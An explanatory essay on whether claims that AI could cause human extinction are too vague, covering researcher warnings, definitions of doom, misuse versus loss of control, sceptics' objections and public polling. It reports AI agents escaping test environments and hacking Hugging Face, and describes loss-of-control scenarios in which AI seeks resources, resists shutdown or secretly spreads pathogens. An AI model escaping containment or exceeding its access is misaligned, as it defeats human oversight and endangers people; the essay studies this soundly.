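# Are AI extinction claims too vague? How to make them concrete and checkable

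## What the extinction claim says

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could kill every human being. They are mostly worried about future systems far more capable than any person, which several companies are now trying to build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about this danger, *Superintelligence*, in 2014, and for years afterwards mainly specialists debated it. In September 2026 the argument reached a mass audience, and many people who were new to it asked how AI would kill everyone.

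### A resignation and a number

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On the social network X he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*).

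Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed him. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes his posts and one by his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

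Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement, not a company forecast or a measurement, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He called the risk from existing models "low" and, according to GDN Online, did not explain how later models might wipe people out.

Journalists tried to explain how AI could kill everyone. Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (Shulman, 2026) summarised a similar attempt by The Wall Street Journal. Axios' editors had told readers that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Forlini also called Coxon's post vague, but she wanted screenshots, emails, a project that somebody could shut down or a law that somebody could pass. That was a different request from asking how AI could kill eight billion people,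 since leaked emails might have satisfied her without explaining this, and a detailed explanation would not have replaced the emails.

Some people also suspected salesmanship, since both companies were planning to go public. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of it could be "PR and marketing". Coxon lacked that obvious motive, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His departure is some evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't bear on whether he is right.

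More eminent people had said the same thing before him, at least four times since 2023 according to Fortune (2026). The best-known statement came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, said in a single sentence that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Leaders from Meta did not sign.

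The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. They explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Brevity let people with quite different fears sign the same text. It also meant that the text contained no mechanism, date or probability.

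### The technology behind the worry

To build a modern AI system, developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and run an automatic procedure, called training, that nudges those numbers towards outputs that score well. (Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text.) Because developers don't write the system's behaviour line by line, they find out what it will do largely by trying it. A misaligned system is one that comes out of training pursuing something other than what people intended.

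An AI agent keeps working toward a goal, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and stops. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts the extinction claim, describes how agents work in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. An ordinary computer program sends the AI model a description of the goal and the current state, and prompts it for the next step. The program carries out that step, records the result, and repeats the process. Millions of software developers use agents like this every day to write code. Newport is troubled by agents that have hacking tools, few checks on what they may do, and days to run unsupervised.

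*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. It is an introduction to the subject for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Worried researchers expect the fastest route to superintelligence to be recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI does some of the research needed to build the next, and the next does it faster. According to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, Coxon told CNN that recursive self-improvement could begin within a year or two, and that current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to the point of extinction.

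Hubinger could call today's risk low and the risk over the decade above 10% without contradicting himself. But the claim is hard to check because it concerns machines that nobody can test yet.

### What "doom" can mean

"P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Published estimates range from nearly zero to 99.99%, partly because people use "doom" to mean different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that are often called by that one name.

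Extinction is the death of every human being, so a disaster that killed billions but left some people alive would not count. If AI-run cyberattacks knocked out power grids and payment systems across several continents, that would be strong evidence that AI can do enormous damage, and perhaps that it can bring societies down. It would not show that AI can kill people who live far from any grid. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that human populations are scattered and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so an extinction argument needs a further mechanism that reaches the survivors. A team at the research organisation RAND used the same strict definition when it studied the question. One of its members wrote in Scientific American that societal collapse "was not enough" for them.

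In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. It is hard to judge whether a collapse is irreversible. A century of ruin after an AI-assisted war would be evidence of a terrible collapse, but whether it was permanent would depend on what was left to rebuild with. Two disasters with the same death toll can lead to very different futures if one destroys the libraries, the skills and the ability to organise, and the other leaves them intact.

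Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but loses its say over the future for good. Nobody has to die, and people might even be comfortable. Shulman mentions a "WALL-E"-style version, after the animated film, in which people gradually hand things over to machines until they can no longer define or even understand their own destiny. Governments and companies delegating more and more decisions to AI would be some evidence for this outcome but hardly any for extinction. It would not be enough to establish permanent disempowerment, because people might still be able to take those decisions back.

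These distinctions matter when reading what individuals said. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". He added, "If that happens then most people could die." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes both sentences. Christiano expects the loss of control, treats the deaths as a possibility, and says "most people" where Hubinger says "all humans". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a different event again when he speaks of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", so it makes little sense to compare his number with Hubinger's. Marks' parenthesis, "(or similarly bad outcomes)", doesn't specify which outcomes count. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human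 extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found it grimly funny and asked what could be *similarly* bad. The usual candidates are irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, but Marks did not name them in the post, and a reader new to the subject had no way to guess them.

### Misuse and loss of control

Most accounts of how AI could cause any of this describe one of two routes. The first is misuse, in which people use an AI system as a tool or weapon to do harm. In the standard example, somebody directs a powerful system to engineer a new virus that could kill everyone, and the system works exactly as its user intends.

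Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count a case as loss of control when systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. In the typical story, AI agents copy and upgrade themselves while pursuing their own goals, and humanity dies in the process. This could happen without any hostility toward people. More resources and continued operation help with almost any task, so a system might seek them even in pursuit of a mundane goal. In an old thought experiment, a superintelligence told to make as many paper clips as possible turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this reasoning does not mean that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who try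 to stop it, a point that popular versions tend to omit.

Bengio and colleagues cover the two routes in separate chapters, with misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The separation is useful in practice because a perfectly obedient system would remove the risk of loss of control but could still help someone commit murder. Both routes could involve the same weapons, though. Researchers have described scenarios in which a misaligned AI secretly spreads a biological agent or manipulates two nuclear-armed states into war. Evidence that AI can help design a pathogen is therefore relevant to both routes, while evidence that AI disobeys its operators is relevant mainly to loss of control.

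Loss of control also describes who is in charge, without specifying whether anyone dies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) states in a footnote that extinction will not always follow, even where people can never regain control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems could not yet create loss-of-control scenarios, and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they might, according to Computer Weekly. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as PBS reported.

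### A modest claim and a strong one

People who say that AI threatens human survival may be making either of two quite different claims. The more modest claim is that extinction is a real possibility, likely enough to justify serious precautions. The 2023 signatories committed themselves only to this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a very mild version of the claim in an Oxford lecture in May 2026, when he spoke of "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet" (NDTV, *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*). Hubinger's estimate sounded alarming, but it belongs here too, because someone who puts the risk at a little over 10% can still think that humanity will very probably survive.

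The case for acting on the modest form of the claim rests on how much is at stake. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he does not know how worried to be, yet he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, since more than eight billion people are alive. This estimate depends on the 0.1% figure, which nobody knows how to measure.

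The strong form of the claim, which Bensinger and colleagues state for MIRI, is that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that such a system would be lethally dangerous. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, state this conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

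Both versions of the strong claim begin with "if". Bensinger and colleagues think that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe, so someone could accept every step of their argument and still give humanity good odds of survival because they expect governments to step in. The strong claim also needs more support than the modest one, since MIRI has to show that the usual ways of avoiding catastrophe (better training methods, timely warnings, human resistance) will probably fail, while a defender of the modest claim has to show only that they might. A critic who finds a flaw in MIRI's argument has therefore not yet answered Hubinger or Clark.

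### The sceptics' complaint

The science writer Philip Ball argued against the September warnings in two articles. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, grants that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but objects that they offered little to support it and that few interviewers minded. Ball writes that when CNN asked Coxon for the scenario that ends in extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent episode in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Ball thinks CNN should have replied, "so that's it? That's all you've got?" Hubinger's 10% figure seemed to him "plucked out of thin air".

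Ball's summary of the interview is a little unfair, because Coxon also described autonomous agents breaching critical infrastructure and producing biological weapons on a mass scale, according to i24NEWS. These are ways of killing people, but nothing in that account explains why they would leave nobody alive, so Ball's question still stands. Hinton supports Ball on the number, even though he gives his own estimate of between 10% and 20%. He told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

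Benthall puts the demand for precision in the terms of ordinary risk analysis, where

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

The exposure is clearly everyone. The hazard in the September posts was "AI", which covers too many things to be useful in the formula. Newport proposes narrowing it to unsupervised agents with dangerous tools, and concludes that companies should stop racing to make those agents more powerful. But he is guessing at what Hubinger meant. Hubinger said he was worried about future systems that improve themselves, and Newport does not believe that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own.

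Ball also objects to the effect of extinction claims on public debate. AI is already being used for fraud, sexual images of children and political deepfakes, he says, and apocalyptic claims may distract from these harms, whether or not anyone intends it. He also argues that such claims help companies avoid blame. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the Hugging Face affair: the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and inadvertently left the model a route to the internet, and they could have shut it down at any time had they been paying attention. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, likewise blames the company's neglect of basic engineering practice and rejects the idea that the models had intentions of their own.

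A month later, Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the real counter-argument is about framing and that the probabilities are a side issue. He argues that the industry has set the terms of debate for years, and that the public defers to its warnings because it assumes the people who make the technology must know best. That is a good reason not to take Hubinger's word for it, but not a reason to think he is wrong, since an interested party can still make a true claim.

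The same goes for the argument about distraction. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) writes that he fears people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people more than he fears AI killing everyone. A person could share this ranking of dangers and still think the chance of extinction is too high to ignore.

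## What the public believes and how it responds to warnings

Ball thinks the public accepts the industry's warnings too readily, but some campaigners who share the industry's fears complain that people hear the word "extinction" and stop listening. Repeated polls of Americans since September 2026 show that most do not dismiss the danger. It is harder to tell what they think the danger is, because pollsters ask about several different things that headline writers lump together as fear of AI.

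### How many people are worried

Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults, on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned. It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The wording makes it easy to agree, because a system that "could potentially threaten" survival may still be very unlikely to end it. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned. The wording does less to explain why 38% said they were very concerned.

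Politico asked a blunter question in a poll of 2,064 American adults, which the London firm Public First ran online between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total is 63%, which the press rounded to two-thirds. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The word "terrified" goes beyond these results, because the answers measure how much risk people see, not how they feel about it.

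Hubinger caused alarm by putting the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The 17% of Americans in Public First's survey seem far more pessimistic, though Public First asked about humanity's eventual fate and set no ten-year limit. Some people tick the most extreme box in any online survey without much thought. But even if half of the 17% did so, many people would still hold a belief closer to MIRI's strong claim than to the modest one that most of the 2023 signatories endorsed.

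Other polls from the same month are about milder concerns. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they would rather slow development than stop it. Harming people falls far short of killing everyone, so this result is little evidence of what people believe about extinction. The same is true of the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September that Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, but they could want that because of job losses, military accidents or distrust of machines.

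When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity. The question allowed only one answer, so the 52% may fear the agents as well. Still, misuse by other people was the public's more common concern, while the September warnings came largely from people who study whether AI systems will do what their makers intend.

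### What a worried answer means

In 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Two people who both put the chance at 1% could answer differently. One might say "very concerned" because a 1% chance of everybody dying is horrifying, while the other might say "not very concerned" because it almost certainly won't happen. So nobody can convert the poll's results into a probability. A rise in concern could mean that people think extinction is more likely, or only that they have been thinking about it more.

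A few pollsters have asked about likelihood directly, but in words rather than numbers. Public First's "moderate" could mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a question from 10 September, asked whether the end of all human life was a "realistic" or "unrealistic" prospect. This differs from asking whether it is likely, because a person can think a house fire is realistic without thinking it likely.

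Jain's poll also measured priority, and the result is odd. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name it. Since 27% thought extinction likely in total, that leaves about 2% who thought so and also put AI near the top of their list. Put differently,

2% ÷ 27% ≈ 7%,

so about 7% of the people who expected AI to wipe out humanity treated it as a leading issue, against 6% of voters generally. Rounding makes the comparison crude, but believing in extinction seems to have made almost no difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

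Jain's title says these voters "don't care", but there are more charitable explanations. Jain gives no date for the extinction they called "likely", and someone who expects it in three hundred years has good reason to worry about rent first. Others may see nobody to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, Labow found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. And some people may have said "likely" without believing it the way they believe their rent is due. The poll Jain describes can't distinguish between these explanations. It also took place in early summer, so the ranking may have changed after Coxon's post.

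An earlier survey found a similar gap. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. When AI was listed as a separate problem, people ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Concern was much higher when the researchers asked about AI as part of a problem people already had, with 57% concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

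None of the questions above would show whether a respondent could describe how AI might kill everyone, and there is little other evidence on that. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed some of the AP-NORC poll's respondents. One of them, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", but his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. One driver can't represent the country, but a poll would count him as concerned whether he had in mind an engineered virus, a film or nothing in particular. Axios' readers complained that the experts were vague, and the people who agree with the experts are at least as likely to be vague.

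### Whether September changed minds

Many people read Coxon's post, but polls showed no notable jump in the share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63% in February, YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in May, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in late September, after the resignation and the events that followed. These organisations worded their questions differently, and Pew let people say they weren't sure, so comparing the polls could miss small changes. But most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast months before they heard of Coxon.

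Fear of extinction, on the other hand, probably did rise. An earlier YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, and 45% were not. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will, so if people answered consistently, at most 41% were concerned about AI then. By September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern about AI at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, both higher than the earlier national figure. But people do not always answer consistently, and pollsters often get higher numbers when they name a specific danger than when they ask about a general one.

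The change since 2023 has been almost entirely among liberals. That year, YouGov's figures were 42% for liberals and 45% for conservatives. Three years later, the figure for liberals had risen 19 points and the figure for conservatives had fallen one. Other polls also found more concern among Democrats than Republicans. In YouGov's poll in late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in AP-NORC's September poll the figures were 76% and 54%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

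The political split is recent. In October 2025 the research group Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 possible worries about AI, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, and found that politics had no statistically significant effect on how worried people were overall. Age, sex, politics and the other personal characteristics studied explained only 8% of the variation between people. Since then, the split has still not extended to every question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, and the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain". Trump has dismissed the warnings and opposed slowing down AI, and his supporters may be following him, although no pollster has tested that.

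Liberals and conservatives heard more or less the same warnings, with the same details missing, but responded differently. This suggests that missing detail is not the main reason people are unconvinced, since it should have held back both groups about equally.

In Britain, too, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing unease after the September warnings. It covered AI's impact in general, so it can't be compared with the American figures on extinction.

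### Eighteen messages, ranked

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues ran what was, until the September warnings, the most detailed test of what would move the public. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand regulation of AI. They also believe the extinction risk is real, so their result was awkward for many of their allies. But it also supports the campaign strategy they recommend.

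They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October they showed these to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four of the messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most compelling and the least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This technique is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form the score of a message is

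(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero. Each respondent answered 15 questions with four messages each, and saw a typical message three or four times, each time alongside a different set of messages.

Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score. The abstract's claim that it was the worst theme "across all demographics" slightly overstates the results. It came last or second to last for most groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

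MaxDiff forces people to choose, which is useful because people who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to everything. But the scores are only relative, so they don't show whether any message would lead people to act. A theme could come last even if every respondent would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages, and jobs could come first even if nobody would act on any of them. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. So the theme that won the test may not be the one that gets people to write to their representative, and the researchers did not check whether anybody did.

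Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that the theme's average would have risen to zero without it. A single clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in a similar way. The test also did not measure whether people believed the messages, and a person can be sure that AI will kill everyone and still find a message about their daughter more compelling.

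Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk. AI-assisted weapons are one way the catastrophe could happen, so this is weak evidence that extinction warnings are too abstract and work better when they name a mechanism. The evidence is weak because the two themes also differ in other ways. People already know what a nuclear bomb does, the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and a weapon of mass destruction usually leaves survivors.

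All of this happened almost a year before the September warnings. Since then, AI agents have broken out of test environments, researchers have resigned in public, and concern among liberals has reached 61%. Repeating the test today might give a different result for extinction.

### What a real incident did to focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a smaller, more recent American exercise, which held two rounds of focus groups in late July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script.

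The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After details of the Hugging Face incident came out, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident for the August script. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

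This is the incident that Coxon offered CNN and that Ball found unimpressive. Ball was judging whether it showed how everybody dies, and it doesn't. The focus groups seem to have been asking whether AI systems could really behave like the ones in films, and a true story about one that escaped and hacked another company was a fairly good answer. Participants started talking about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script may have encouraged this, because in August it included an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood.

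That is one of several reasons not to rely heavily on the comparison. Engagious changed more than one part of the script between rounds, for example replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one about dehumanisation. It gives no figures for the size of the effect, and no group heard the old script in August, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the incident, the rest of the script or the different participants. Mitchell pointed out that the engineers had switched off the usual safeguards, and listeners who also learned this might have been less horrified.

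Participants in the July groups also supported the six policies that Engagious described, including government testing of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The national polls are consistent with this. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least some people must want the standards for other reasons.

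In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023), the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked people which events could cause human extinction, showed them a news item about AI, and asked again. More of them named AI the second time. An increase is to be expected minutes after reading about AI, and some people may have guessed what the researchers were hoping for. The result shows that a person can take in the idea from one article, but not whether they still hold it a month later.

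### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about various dangers.

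Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which worried them much more to begin with. This counts against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of extinction leaves less for deepfakes. It is also stronger evidence than the focus groups provide, because participants were randomly assigned to groups that should have differed only in what they read.

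National polls also suggest that the talk of extinction in September 2026 did not push everyday harms out of people's minds. That month, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. Eight in ten people wanted AI kept under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders report that about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

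But Ball could accept all of this and keep most of his complaint, because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. An editor who sends three reporters after Coxon can't also send them after a deepfake ring, even if readers are still worried about deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured people's attitudes and found no distraction there. Testing for distraction in the press and legislatures would require counting articles, hearings and bills over time.

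### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages performed poorly. They took all three from research on other subjects and did not test any of them on AI, so the MaxDiff result can at most be consistent with them.

One possible reason people dismiss extinction warnings is that they avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they play down or reject whatever reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies of cancer care and advertising, and they expect people to dismiss a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" once the shock has worn off. The theory is in some doubt, since a large replication project called Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce one of its classic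 experiments. It also fits poorly with other evidence in their paper. The stories that drew the most public interest, judging by Google searches, were about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and those stories are also about death. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe raised concern, whereas the theory suggests people would dismiss them.

The next reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to pay one grain of rice for the first square and twice as many for each square after that. The last square alone then requires 2⁶³ grains, or about nine quintillion. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate such growth, even educated people who know about the error. It could matter here because recursive self-improvement, if it happens, might start slowly and then go very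 fast. But sceptics dispute whether AI will improve like that, and it would be unfair to attribute Newport's doubts about the technology, for instance, to this error. Also, 64% of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so the public seems at least partly aware of its speed.

The last of the three, the self-reference effect, originally described how people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but everyone knows what it is like to need a job, and most people have children or were once lonely teenagers. Of the three explanations, this one best fits the ranking of the themes, but it fits the details less well. The people who responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children were those over 65 with adult children, many of whom must have retired. People without children ranked the messages about children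 second. The effect can explain these results only if worrying about a grandchild, or about children in general, counts as relating something to oneself, and under a definition that broad it is hard to say what wouldn't count.

The 1983 film *The Day After* is an obvious difficulty for this explanation, because it moved public opinion even though few people alive have seen a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reasonably answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to name up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic, and people have seen pictures of all three. On this account, the Hugging Face story worked because it gave people something to picture, which vague warnings from executives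 did not do. This plausibly explains what Engagious saw, and a controlled experiment could test it quite cheaply.

Distrust of the messenger has the most direct evidence about AI of any explanation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Engagious' conservatives were unmoved by those same leaders. In the June 2025 survey, 42% of people across the five countries thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought that they did. Such wide distrust also makes Ball's argument about deference harder to sustain, since the public does not seem to believe AI executives on the assumption that they must know best.

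Yet about half of people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can distrust someone and still believe his warning, just as a patient who suspects a surgeon is greedy may still take him seriously when he says the operation could go wrong. So distrust could make people want outside regulation without making them doubt the danger, and the polls seem to fit this explanation better than the idea that people dismiss the warnings.

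Trippenbach and colleagues mention only in passing that people take many of their opinions from those around them, a finding that goes back to studies of American elections in the 1940s. This would account for the growing gap between liberals and conservatives, which fear of death and bad arithmetic can't explain because they should affect both groups alike. Helplessness, which Trippenbach and colleagues don't mention, may matter too. Theusch, the truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." If many people feel the same, that would help explain how a quarter of voters could think extinction likely and still rank other issues higher. It would be easy to test whether a message that gives people something to do changes this, and more useful than testing again which sentence is most compelling.

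### Persuading people and informing them

Nearly all of this research is about persuasion. The researchers measured whether people became more worried, preferred one sentence to another, or became more supportive of regulation. These measures make sense for a campaign, and Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from them that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. Whether it is honest to win support by talking about one danger in order to reduce another is a separate question. A message can also do well on all these measures without teaching people anything about extinction.

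Engagious recommends a script that starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves on to the Hugging Face incident, AI as a threat to humanity, and finally government action. It follows this order because people who already agree with the opening are more willing to follow the rest. But the script doesn't explain how a system that hacked a company would go on to kill people who live far from any computer, so a participant could finish it alarmed and still be unable to answer CNN's question to Coxon.

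Information should also be able to make people less worried. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet create loss-of-control scenarios, and learning this should make someone who thinks extinction almost certain a little calmer. Learning that agents have since escaped from tests should make someone who sees no risk less sure. A good explanation would bring these two people's views closer together, but it might leave their average level of concern unchanged and so fail a persuasion test.

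Researchers would need different questions to find out whether people understand the claim. They could ask participants to describe one way AI might cause human extinction, say whether it would leave any survivors, and name something that would change their minds. They could then give one group a bare warning, such as the 2023 statement, and another a detailed scenario, and ask again. They would need to measure concern separately from understanding, because a detailed story may make an event feel more probable without giving better reason to expect it.

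## When vagueness counts against a claim

Adding detail to a warning does not always make it easier to check. A novelist could describe humanity's last hour in detail without helping readers judge whether it was likely. "Everyone will be dead by 2036" contains almost no detail, but it would be clearly false if anyone were alive in 2037. So when people call the extinction claim vague, it matters what they think is missing.

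### Three different faults

Some claims leave the outcome undefined. Dario Amodei, for example, hasn't said whether a long depression or a lost war would count as things going "really, really badly", so nobody could say in 2040 whether they had. A speaker can easily fix this by saying what he means.

Other claims have a clear outcome but no mechanism, as Ball complained when Coxon answered CNN's question about extinction with the Hugging Face hack. Experts often leave such gaps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the arguments about AI risk in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and about a third of all causal claims were unstated. Optimists left premises unstated too, and pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion (5.85 against 5.47).

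A missing mechanism matters less when there is a good record of results. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they had seen it work. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, so the case that it could depends more on explaining how it would happen.

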